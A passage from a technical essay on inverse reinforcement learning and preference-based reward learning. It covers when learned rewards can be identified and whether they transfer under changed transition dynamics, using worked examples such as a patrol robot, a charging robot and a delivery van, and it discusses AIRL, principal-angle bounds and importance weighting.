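The value of an action, Q(s, a), already averages over next states, so redistribution doesn't change it. Skalse and colleagues show that redistribution also doesn't change any data that can be calculated from these values, including regret labels and, under the usual models of experts, an expert's demonstrations.

In the source task, driving fast has a regret of 0 and driving slowly has a regret of 0.9, so a judge who compares regret prefers a fast drive to a slow one 71% of the time. This holds even when the fast drive ends in a crash, because the crash was bad luck after a good decision. All three rewards in the table predict exactly these answers. Adding the next state to the network's inputs doesn't help with these labels, and the network can then assign any value to a crash, as long as the value for a safe drive compensates.

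A judge who adds up the rewards in each segment reacts to the crash itself and nearly always prefers a slow drive to a crashed one. Moving reward between a safe drive and a crash would change these preferences, so return-based comparisons of segments can detect the change. This is consistent with the theorem that such comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition.

But the theorem assumes unlimited data, and crashes are rare in the source. A set of 100 fast drives has a 37% chance of containing no crashes. It also takes fewer labels to learn that a crash is bad than to learn how bad it is. Choosing correctly on the icy roads only requires knowing that a fast drive ending in a crash is worth less than about −1.3. If it were worth exactly that, the judge would pick the slow drive over it 91% of the time, so fifty answers in a row for the slow drive would be strong evidence that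 it is worth less. If the target's crash probability were 0.11, slow driving would still be slightly better, but the threshold would be −7.1. Choosing correctly would then require distinguishing a judge who errs once in 8,100 comparisons from one who errs once in 3,300.

For regret labels, allowing only state-action rewards rules out redistribution, because each action then has only one reward value, and the action values determine the reward uniquely. But according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it too. In the driving example, the unique reward for driving fast is 1.9, the number that causes the mistake on ice.

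### The case for state-only rewards

A state-action reward can encode the transition law even if the true reward doesn't depend on next states. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From the start, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, and from either one the agent returns to the start. The agent receives a reward of 1 in A and −1 in B. The learned reward comes one step earlier, giving 1 for choosing a at the start and −1 for choosing b. This is potential shaping, so it leads to the same behaviour. If the effects of the two actions are then swapped, the agent trained on the learned reward still chooses a and repeatedly visits B. A state-only reward can't cause this mistake, because it doesn't assign values to actions.

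Fu and colleagues built their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), around this observation. It learns from an expert's demonstrations. One network learns to tell the expert's transitions from those of a policy in training, while the policy learns to imitate the expert. The first network scores each transition with

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

If training succeeds, f equals the expert's advantage. If the task is also deterministic, its true reward depends only on the state, and its transition law meets a condition explained below, then g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant. We keep g for the target task and discard h. Regret labels also reveal advantages, so in principle we could split a function fitted to them in the same way.

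Two theorems support restricting the reward to states. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the transition law meets a "decomposability condition", and that a learned state-only reward explains the expert's behaviour. The learned reward then equals the true one plus a constant, so it gives the optimal policy under every transition law, provided the agent's actions can't affect when an episode ends. Conversely, a reward that gives the optimal policy under every transition law must depend only on the state (Theorem 5.2).

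The converse also assumes that the true reward is state-only. The true driving reward depends on the next state, yet it works for any crash probability. Even when the true reward is state-only, the theorem as stated has an exception. In the three-state example, suppose the learned reward gives 1 for arriving in A and −1 for arriving in B, whichever action led there. After the swap, the agent still correctly chooses b, because this is potential shaping on whole transitions, which is safe under any dynamics. The proof of Theorem 5.2 uses a reward on states and actions, and its conclusion holds for rewards of that kind.

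Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on random tasks with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, while the state-action version recovered a shaped advantage. Under a new transition law, the policy trained on that shaped advantage did only slightly better than acting at random. They also learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130, while one trained on the true reward scored 316. The original running policy, copied by another imitation method, scored −59.

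*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) relies on Theorem 5.1 for a different method. The method learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state, and it does not need the extra function h. Its guarantee for new dynamics depends on the same condition on the transition law.

### When a state-only reward can be recovered

Suppose the true reward r and a learned reward r′ are both state-only and both explain the expert's behaviour. Then there is a function f of the state such that, for every state s and every action a,

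$$r'(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s') - f(s)$$

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the average of f over next states must be the same for every action. If only a constant f can satisfy this, r′ equals r plus a constant. Otherwise the learned reward can be wrong in ways that the source data doesn't reveal.

For example, a patrol robot circles the four rooms of the old building endlessly. Its two commands, "clockwise" and "anticlockwise", always move it to the next room in that direction. It earns 1 for each step it spends in the kitchen and nothing elsewhere, and the discount factor is 0.9. Let f be 0 in the mail room and the office, and 10 in the corridor and the kitchen. Every move takes the robot from a room in one pair to a room in the other, so both commands always give the same average value of f in the next room. The learned reward can then be 9 in the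 mail room and the office, −10 in the corridor and −9 in the kitchen. In the source task, the errors cancel because the robot alternates between the pairs.

In the target task, a motor fault makes the "anticlockwise" action leave the robot where it is. Starting in the mail room, the robot should go clockwise to the kitchen and stay there, for a return of 7.3. If it maximizes the learned reward, it stays in the mail room forever, for a return of 0.

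This building fails the decomposability condition, which requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The mail room can lead to the corridor or the kitchen, so those two are linked. The corridor can lead to the mail room or the office, so those two are linked as well, but nothing links the first pair to the second. The condition is sufficient in deterministic tasks, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restricts its statement of the recovery theorem for AIRL to such tasks.

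Theorem 5.1 has no such restriction and fails when transitions involve chance. Suppose the patrol robot's wheels slip, so that each command works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. From the mail room, the robot can now end up in the mail room, the corridor or the kitchen, and all four rooms are linked. But both commands slip equally often, so they still give the same average of f. The learned reward can be 8.1 in the mail room and the office, −9.1 in the corridor and −8.1 in the kitchen, and after the motor fault the robot again stays in the mail room. The error in the proof is the step that requires f to be equal in all the states that can come next, when only the averages have to agree.

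Cao and colleagues made this criticism using a task with a single action. An expert with no choices reveals nothing about the reward, however well the states are linked. They also point out that with n states and k actions, a policy provides n(k − 1) independent numbers, while a state-action reward has nk unknowns, so n of them always remain undetermined. A state-only reward has n unknowns, so two actions may be enough to determine it up to a constant. They are not enough for the patrol robot, because its two commands provide overlapping information.

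Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed replacing decomposability with a condition on a matrix. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy, and I the identity matrix. They require

$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |S| - 1$$

where |S| is the number of states. In their counterexample to the older condition, one of three states leads to all three with equal probability, and the other two lead only to themselves. All three states are linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2.

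This condition doesn't solve the problem either. By a standard result on Markov chains, the rank falls below |S| − 1 only if there are two or more separate groups of states that the expert can never leave after entering. The patrol robot does not have two such groups, so it meets the condition with a rank of 3, but its reward still can't be recovered. Averaging over the expert's policy removes the differences between actions, which are needed to recover the reward. The argument also requires the discount factor γ to approach 1, because γP − I has full rank for any smaller value.

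Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives a requirement that does cover random transitions: any function of the next state that has the same expected value for every action must be constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a rank test for recovering a state-only reward from one expert. One such test takes the differences between the next-state probabilities of different actions in each state and stacks them in a single matrix, which must have rank |S| − 1. For the patrol robot the rank is 2, one too low. Adding a "wait" command raises it to 3, because the expert then also reveals how staying in a room compares with leaving it. Data from a second environment with a different transition law can also supply the missing information.

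Transition laws are usually unknown, so Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a random transition matrix P would satisfy the condition on P − I. They drew each row of P uniformly from all possible probability distributions. As the number of states grows, P − I has exactly one singular value of zero and all the others are close to 1, so its rank is |S| − 1 with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave the same result, which also holds with a limited number of known obstacles. They conclude that AIRL transfers poorly because of the training algorithm, not the condition. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that trains only on runs from the current policy, then training the target policy with one that also reuses older runs.

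The conclusion about the condition is plausible for random tasks. If each action's transition matrix is drawn independently, the differences between the matrices will almost certainly have the required rank too. But in such a task the agent can jump from any state to any other in one step. A robot in a building can reach only neighbouring rooms in one step, and its actions often fail in the same way, so a result about random matrices is weak evidence that its reward can be recovered.

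### What a state-only reward leaves out

Some preferences are about how an agent does something. Suppose a judge prefers a robot arm that sets a glass down gently. If the state records only positions, a gentle and a rough placement can pass through the same states and earn the same state-only reward, and so can movements that take different amounts of effort. Recording speed and contact force in the state would solve this. A state-only reward also works in the driving example if the state records the car's speed and whether it has crashed, because the reward can then penalize the crash itself rather than the decision to drive fast.

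Skalse and colleagues point out that a task's designer can always add states like these, so the choice between the three kinds of reward usually makes little difference. It matters when someone learns a reward from existing data, because the data may lack the extra information. For example, old video clips don't show how hard the gripper squeezed.

Expressing a preference about transitions as a state-only reward can make the reward depend on the transition law. The delivery robot loses 2 for entering the kitchen, however long it stays. A state-only reward has to penalize each step spent there. If the robot has a 9 in 10 chance of leaving the kitchen at each step, a visit lasts 1.1 steps on average, so a penalty of 1.8 per step gives the right average total of 2, ignoring discounting. If a thick carpet lowers that chance to 3 in 10, a visit lasts 3.3 steps on average, and the same penalty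 adds up to 6.

Fu and colleagues also compared the two versions of AIRL on imitation with no change of dynamics. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the state-action version scored 1,840. On a swimming robot, the scores were 136 and 139. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap for Half-Cheetah comes from information missing from the state and how much comes from training being more difficult.

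Whether to accept this limitation depends on how the judges compare segments. If they add up the rewards in each segment, there is little reason to accept it, because their labels can support a reward that takes the next state as an input. If they compare regret, a state-only reward may be the only kind their labels can determine well enough to use under a new transition law.

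## How far the transition law may change

A state-only reward may be the safest choice when judges compare regret, but many tasks need a reward that also depends on the action. Whether such a reward works under a new transition law depends on how much the law changes and on which source environments supplied the data. Researchers have proved most of the theorems on this question for demonstrations, not for preference labels. They assume an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises return plus a bonus for acting randomly. This expert takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often:

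$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, λ is the weight of the bonus, and the values Q and V include future bonuses. The right-hand side is a kind of advantage, so the expert's choices give much the same information as regret labels. Close counterparts of the theorems therefore hold for judges who compare regret, but the theorems are less relevant to judges who add up rewards.

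| Unlimited source data | What it leaves open | Effect of a new transition law |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's choices, or regret labels | Shaping under the source's law | Can change the best policy |
| Comparisons of whole runs by return | Shaping on whole transitions; unreachable transitions | Harmless if every target transition was reachable in the source |
| Comparisons of all segments by return | Impossible transitions | Harmless if every target transition was possible in the source |

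The table assumes noisy judges, a fixed discount factor and, in its first row, a reward on states and actions.

### Shaping that works under only one law

Shaping a whole transition adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. A reward on states and actions can include only the average of this term:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The transition law P now appears in the added term. An expert's behaviour leaves exactly this term undetermined, however much data there is. Kang credits this theorem to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues.

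In a two-state example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the learned reward is the reverse of the true one. Suppose the two states are a robot at its charger and the robot away from it. The robot has two commands, "wait" and "go", and earns 1 for each step at the charger. The discount factor is 0.9. In the source task, the robot is at the charger on the next step with probability 0.25, whichever command it uses. A potential of 2 at the charger and 0 away from it then adds 0.9 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.45 to the reward for every action away from the charger, and 0.45 − 2 = −1.55 to the reward for every action at it. The shaped reward is 0.45 away from the charger and −0.55 at it, which is the true reward with its sign reversed, plus a constant 0.45.

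In the target, a robot that is away stays away if it waits and reaches the charger if it goes, and once there it never leaves. The same potential should now add 0 for waiting, 1.8 for going and −0.2 at the charger, and these additions would leave the best policy unchanged. But the learned reward still contains the source's numbers, so the robot mostly waits where it is. This costs it the 4.81 mentioned earlier. (The formula printed in the paper lets the robot leave the charger by waiting, which would give a loss of about 1.1. The reported 4.81 fits the law described here.)

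### Adding a second source

An expert with the same reward in a second environment can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues gave a condition for this, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turned it into an equivalent test that is easier to check. Each expert's policy πₖ gives one expression for the shared reward:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_k(a \mid s) + v_k(s) - \gamma_k \sum_{s'} P_k(s' \mid s,a)\, v_k(s')$$

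The policies are known, but the value functions v₁ and v₂ are not. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, with 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. No data can fix all of them, because adding a constant to the reward never changes either expert's behaviour. The reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if this is the only freedom left:

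$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E - \gamma_1 P_1,\;\; E - \gamma_2 P_2\,\big] = 2|S| - 1$$

The matrix E copies each state's value to all of its actions. In words, only constant shaping is undetectable in both environments.

The patrol robot from the previous section passes this test if its expert demonstrates both with and without the motor fault. The clockwise command works the same way with or without the fault, so v₁ and v₂ must be equal. The anticlockwise command moves the robot only without the fault, so neighbouring rooms must have the same value, which leaves only a constant undetermined. The fault that made the robot's learned reward fail is therefore very informative if it occurs in the source data.

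Some rewards remain ambiguous however many experts are observed. Suppose the state includes the room temperature, which the robot can't affect in any source. A reward that depends only on temperature doesn't affect what any expert does, so it can't be inferred from their behaviour. An error in this part of the reward is harmless while the temperature stays outside the robot's control, but could matter in a target building where the robot can switch on a heater.

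Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite an earlier result that recovering the reward up to a constant is necessary and sufficient for exact transfer to a set of transition laws that includes small changes in every direction. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts* gives a weaker condition for transfer to a particular third environment. In practice, the rank test is fragile because people have to estimate the transition laws, and a small estimation error can make a matrix pass when it should fail.

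### Sources that barely differ

Even when the transition laws are known exactly, meeting the rank condition may be of little use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a second source to the charger example. In this source, the robot is at the charger on the next step with probability 0.75, or 0.75 − β if it waits while away from the charger. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, however small.

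Suppose β is 0.01. An expert who values the charger chooses "go" about 50.2% of the time when away from it, and an expert with the reversed reward does so 49.8% of the time. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes around 200,000 observed choices. A judge who compares regret would produce almost the same percentages, so about as many regret labels would be needed. A judge who adds up rewards prefers a step at the charger to a step away from it 73% of the time in either source, so about 15 labels would be enough.

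Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how much two subspaces differ in direction. For each transition law, the possible shaping terms form a subspace with |S| dimensions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used. The first angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constants. The second angle, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

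In the charger example, each transition law has only one direction of shaping, apart from constants. The angle between the two sources' directions is about 0.4 degrees when β is 0.01 and 36 degrees when β is 0.75. Data from each source confines the reward to a narrow strip along that source's direction. The smaller the angle between the strips, the longer their overlap, and a long overlap can contain both the true reward and its reverse.

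### Guarantees and their constants

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this picture into two guarantees. They measure loss as a discounted average per step, so the loss of 4.81 becomes 0.48. Suppose each source expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. With two sources (Theorem 3.10), the learned reward is ε-transferable to every transition law on the same states and actions, with

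$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

The constant σ limits how wrong a reward can be when the experts look nearly optimal under it, and η limits how much loss a wrong reward can cause. At small angles, halving the angle quadruples the error bound.

With one source (Theorem 3.11), the guarantee covers only laws close to the source's law P₀:

$$\varepsilon_P = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}(P_0,P)\right\}$$

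D is the largest distance between any two rewards under consideration, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the laws. Transfer from one source therefore requires all the angles between its law and the target's to be small, while transfer from two sources requires the second angle between the two sources' laws to be large. More data reduces ε̂ but not the term with θ_max.

The constants are enormous. In the charger example with β = 0.75, rewards between −1 and 1, and a weight of 1 on the randomness bonus, the paper's formula gives an ε of about 10¹⁹ times ε̂. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 per step, the experts would have to be within about 10⁻²⁰ of optimal under the learned reward. The number of demonstrations that the paper's algorithm needs grows as 1/ε̂², which is roughly 10⁴⁰ here. Using a randomness bonus based on Tsallis entropy instead reduces the factor of 10¹⁹ to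 about 2 × 10¹³.

The one-source guarantee is also very weak here. Even with perfect source data, it rules out the largest possible loss only if θ_max is below about 0.4 degrees. A simpler bound in the paper's appendix does so up to about 20 degrees. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their constants tend to be large and leave open whether smaller ones exist.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's experiment is more encouraging. An agent moved around a grid, and with probability β the wind pushed it one cell further. One expert demonstrated in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The researchers tested the learned reward in a south wind, and in a grid without wind where the actions had swapped meanings. They varied β from 0.01 to 1 and used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger winds increased the second principal angle, and the learned reward was closer to the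 true one and worked better in both test grids. This supports using the angle to compare possible sources, although the formula is useless for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

### Small changes and the negative results

The one-source guarantee seems to contradict a theorem from the previous section. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, shows that when data can't detect redistribution over next states, even a tiny change in the transition law leaves two rewards that fit the data but rank policies in opposite orders. The same paper proves that any change in the discount factor has this effect if the data can't detect potential shaping and actions influence the next state somewhere. The discount result applies to expert demonstrations, regret labels, and whole-run comparisons by a judge who discounts as the task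 does.

Changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 in the delivery robot's building shows how both can be true. Without slips, the corridor run beats the kitchen run by 2. Shaping with a kitchen potential of X adds 0.9X for entering the kitchen and subtracts X for leaving it. After discounting, these cancel at 0.9 but add 0.01X to the kitchen run at 0.89. The shaping sends the robot the wrong way only if X exceeds 200, which would make the reward at least 177 for entering the kitchen and −191 or less for leaving it for the office. If we know that all rewards in this building are between −20 and 20, X can be at most about 26, and the kitchen run gains less than 0.3.

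In Skalse and Abate's theorems, the rewards can grow without limit as the change shrinks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour fix the largest distance between rewards, D, in advance, so a small enough change can do only limited harm. Skalse and Abate's distance is at its maximum when the ranking is completely reversed, even if the returns differ by only a thousandth of a point, whereas the ε in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee is the return lost. They also consider only rewards on states and actions, which excludes redistribution.

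I would rely on the local guarantee only where there is a good reason to limit the size of the rewards. Other restrictions can also help, such as one Skalse and Abate mention, which allows only rewards that are nonzero for a single transition. No two such rewards differ by potential shaping, so their negative result for discount factors no longer applies, but the true reward must have this form.

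A second discount factor in the source data can even help. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts* proves that two experts in the same environment with different discount factors can reveal the reward up to a constant. The condition is the rank test for state-only rewards from the previous section, which the patrol robot passes only if it can also wait.

Changing the starting state is much less of a problem. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that if two rewards have the same optimal policies in an environment, they still do after the starting state changes. This assumes that the source data determines what to do in every state, including those where the robot rarely started.

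### What carries over to preference labels

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's argument has one step that goes from data to reward error and another that goes from reward error to loss. Their Lemma 3.6 contains both, as a lower and an upper bound on the loss. The upper bound holds for any two rewards in the class they consider, so it doesn't matter whether the learned one came from demonstrations or labels. The appendix has a version that also works without the randomness bonus. In ordinary units of return, it is

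$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\; \min_{\Phi}\, \max_{s,a}\, \big|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a) - \text{shaping}_{\Phi,P'}(s,a)\big|$$

Shaping under the target's law P′ doesn't change which policy is best, so we may remove it before measuring the error. If the remaining error is at most δ everywhere, it changes each policy's return by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The policy that is best under the learned reward can therefore fall short of the true best by at most 2δ / (1 − γ). With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the shortfall is at most 2.

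If the judge adds up rewards and the labels fix the reward of every transition in the target to within δ, the loss is at most 2δ / (1 − γ), however much the transition law changes. A small δ is hard to get for transitions that were rare in the source.

For judges who compare regret, the geometry of the two strips also carries over. A reward equals its optimal advantage plus shaping by its own value function. If the learned and true advantages differ by at most e in a source, measured as the length of the whole vector of errors, the rewards therefore differ by at most e once we remove shaping under that source's law. Combining this with the paper's lemma on two strips and the upper bound above gives

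$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2e}{(1-\gamma)\sin(\theta_2/2)}$$

With the charger sources at β = 0.75, the loss is at most about 65e. This is far better than the factor of 10¹⁹, partly because it assumes we already know how accurate the advantages are. Estimating the advantages can take many labels. If the judge is nearly indifferent between two segments, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 2/√n with n labels, or 0.1 with 400. When the gap is 7, the judge errs only about once in 1,100 comparisons, and reaching the same standard error takes roughly 275 times as many labels.

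A complete theorem for preference data would need a model of the judge, a bound on the reward error for a given number of labels, and a condition that the labels cover what the target policy does. If the target's transition law is estimated, the theorem would also need to account for the estimation error. Someone may already have proved such a theorem, but each of the closest results I know of lacks at least one of these parts.

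*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a bound with two terms, one for errors in a learned transition law and one for errors in a reward learned from preferences. The first term shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded transitions, and the second with the square root of the number of preference labels. This is close to the form needed for transfer between tasks, but both kinds of data concern the same environment. The method also collects labels on runs simulated in the learned model, which removes a coverage factor from the reward term, and reusing old labels from another task would bring that factor back.

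*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) distinguishes error caused by too few labels from error caused by a wrong model of the dynamics. The true state is hidden, so a program uses the learned model to estimate which states each recorded run passed through. The model is used to interpret these old runs, not to plan in a new task, and the paper leaves training a policy to future work. It also requires that taking the same action in any two states can lead to the same next state. A delivery robot that can reach only neighbouring rooms fails this condition, because going north from the mail room and going north from the kitchen never lead to the same place.

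*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies transfer to a specific new environment. It allows the transition law, the discount factor and the randomness bonus to change, and proves bounds for finite data from just one source environment. One source is enough because the paper assumes that the average reward of a reference policy is already known in every state, for instance that waiting earns nothing. This assumption fixes the potential, but it has to be true. If waiting is assumed to earn nothing, a robot that earns 1 by waiting at its charger violates it. The source data must also cover the states and actions that the target's best policy visits. The data are again demonstrations, but the same assumption would also remove the shaping ambiguity that regret labels leave.

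Lazzati and Metelli's framework includes the case considered here, in which comparisons of trajectories are used to plan under new dynamics. But the algorithm they analyse only estimates how much better one given policy is than another.

Some general bounds also hold regardless of how the reward was learned. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) bounds a policy's loss using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores potential shaping. *STARC* (2023) points out that a bound of this kind holds under any transition law but doesn't limit the loss relative to what a policy could have gained. Suppose two reward functions assign the same very large reward to a transition that is impossible in the target task, and disagree about everything else. The EPIC distance between them is small, yet a policy trained on one could do as badly as possible under the other.

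*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) uses the distance between the transition laws to bound the performance gap from reusing a reward. The bound grows at least as fast as the square of 1 / (1 − γ), so it quickly becomes uninformative as tasks get longer.

### Choosing where to collect data

If the source environments matter this much, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. Villin and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses the environment for an expert's next demonstration. It goes through the available transition laws in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the law under which a demonstration would reveal the most about parts of the reward that are still uncertain and affect behaviour.

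After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the worst loss over the available laws is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}$$

Here d_U is the number of independent parts of the reward that can be learned from the available laws together, and d⋆ also accounts for noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves this bound. The number of laws affects the length of the opening phase but not this rate. The corresponding bound for taking the laws in turn grows with the number of laws.

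The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert maximizes this reward plus a known bonus for randomness. The opening phase may use at most half the rounds, m must not be too large, and the algorithm must be given the transition laws. For a law outside the set, the bound has an extra term for parts of the reward that demonstrations under the available laws don't reveal. More demonstrations in the same environments can't reduce this term.

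Villin and colleagues tested the algorithm on sets of 100 random mazes with 49 cells each. Active choice without the opening phase needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. The paper's reported saving of up to five times comes from this comparison, but the guarantee doesn't cover the version without the opening phase. The full algorithm matched that version's loss after about 60 demonstrations.

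They also measured the worst loss on 1,000 unseen laws, after 100 demonstrations in small random tasks with ten available laws.

| How the sources were chosen | Laws all about equally different | Some laws similar, others isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no opening phase | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active, with opening phase | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Each law in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One law throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |

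When the transition laws were all about equally different, most of the benefit came from using several of them, and actively choosing among them added little. Active choice helped more when some of the laws were nearly redundant.

The algorithm often chose mazes with no path to any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the reachable cells are equally valuable. A judge who compares regret would be indifferent between moves there, and that indifference would show the same thing.

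The paper doesn't cover preference labels, but its approach could help choose the buildings in which to question judges. For regret labels, one would look for buildings whose transition laws differ in the right directions. For judges who add up rewards, the choice of building matters because it determines which transitions can appear in the clips.

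## When source trajectories can be reused

Anyone who reuses preference labels usually has the labelled trajectories too. These can be used as judged examples to help fit a reward, or as records of the dynamics from which an algorithm learns what follows each action. If the transition law changes, the trajectories may still be valid for fitting the reward even when they no longer describe the dynamics correctly.

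Suppose a judge compared two complete runs of the van before the tree fell. The run through x has a partial return of −2 and the run through y has −7, so a judge who adds up rewards prefers the run through x. This label remains true of the two runs after the tree falls, so it still helps fit the reward.

But the van can no longer make the run through x. Algorithms that learn from recorded transitions typically estimate an action's value as its reward plus the value of the next recorded state. From the old run, such an algorithm would calculate that driving straight on from x is worth −1, and the van would end up at the tree. Deleting the run therefore helps train the policy, but it also removes correct information about the reward.

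### Possible, likely and covered transitions

A transition is possible if its probability is above zero, and likely if the target policy will often make it. It is covered if the source data contains enough examples of it. The van and thick carpet examples show that a transition can have some of these properties without the others.

| Transition | Probability after the action, target | Share of attempts in the source data |
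|---|---|---|
| x, straight on, depot | 0 | All |
| x, straight on, x | 1 | None |
| Corridor, east, office | 0.3 | 9 in 10 |
| Corridor, east, corridor | 0.7 | 1 in 10 |

A transition that appears in the source data but is impossible in the target task can mislead the policy. If a transition is likely in the target task but missing from the source data, the data can't be used to estimate its frequency or reward. The carpet example is the mildest case, because the data contains both outcomes, but in the wrong proportions.

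### Weighting by probability

Wrong proportions can be corrected with weights. The weight of a transition is its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source, and the weight of a segment is the product over its steps:

$$w(s,a,s') = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{\text{source}}(s' \mid s,a)}, \qquad w(\sigma) = \prod_t w(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

This product is the ratio of the segment's probability in the target task to its probability in the source task, given the same policy and starting state. The policy's action probabilities cancel because they are the same in both tasks. If the target policy is different, each step's factor must also be multiplied by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities.

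A segment's weight is the product of its transitions' weights, so small differences compound. If every transition in a ten-step segment has a weight of 0.9, the segment's weight is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A single step that is impossible in the target task makes the segment's weight zero, even if the other nine are as likely there as in the source task. Many methods therefore select single transitions, which lets them keep the other nine.

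On the thick carpet, a successful move out of the corridor has a weight of 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3, and a slip has a weight of 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. The weights average 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 7 = 1 over the source data, as they should. But the rare slips carry most of the total weight, so 100 weighted attempts give about as much information as 20 attempts from the target. The loss multiplies with each further attempt in a segment, so 100 weighted segments of three attempts give less information than one such segment from the target. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) names this high variance in the weights as the main weakness of weighting when coverage is limited. Weighting also can't supply missing transitions. The old record of driving straight on from x gets a weight of zero, and there is no record of staying at x to replace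 it.

In practice nobody knows the two transition laws, but two classifiers can be used to estimate their ratio. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DARA, a method from 2022, does this. One classifier takes a state, an action and the next state, and estimates the odds that they came from the target data. The other estimates the same odds from only the state and action. Dividing the first odds by the second removes the effect of how often each dataset contains the action.

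Suppose the data contain 1,000 attempts to leave the corridor in the source, 100 of which are slips, and 100 attempts in the target, 70 of which are slips. The odds that a slip came from the target rather than the source are 70 to 100, or 0.7. The odds that an attempt of any kind came from the target are 100 to 1,000, or 0.1. Dividing 0.7 by 0.1 gives 7, the correct weight for a slip.

DARA then adds a multiple of the ratio's logarithm to the reward of each source transition. With the multiplier of 0.1 that Qiao and colleagues used, the reward for a successful move out of the corridor falls by about 0.11 and the reward for a slip rises by about 0.19. These adjusted rewards are for training a policy and no longer measure what the judge values, so anyone working from preferences should fit the reward to the labels before adjusting it.

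A partial-return label stays valid without such a weight. Weights might help a small reward network fit the transitions that matter in the target task, but a weight of zero would discard the comparison between the van's two runs, which may be the only evidence about the road to y.

### Rewards outside the data

A reward network returns a number for any input, including transitions that no judge has seen, such as "x, straight on, x". A network that takes only the state and action would give this transition the same reward as reaching the depot, which happens to be correct here because both earn −1. A network that also takes the next state has not been trained on this input and could return almost any number. The driving example required the network to take the next state, but doing so also creates more inputs on which the network has no data.

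Training a policy makes these errors worse because it favors transitions with high predicted rewards. Suppose a policy can choose among 20 equally good, unfamiliar transitions, and the network's errors on them are random, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted reward will be about 1.9 too high on average.

The feeding robot of Tien and colleagues (2022) failed in this general way. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues trained new policies on several learned rewards in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). For a simulated robot arm, a policy trained on a reward fitted to preferences scored 32.8, compared with 82.4 for one trained on the true reward. A policy trained on a reward fitted directly to numerical rewards scored 82.3, so the policy-training algorithm probably did not cause the low score. The problem did not appear in a game of avoiding bouncing balls,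 where the policy trained on the preference reward scored 10.8, compared with 9.6 for the one trained on the true reward.

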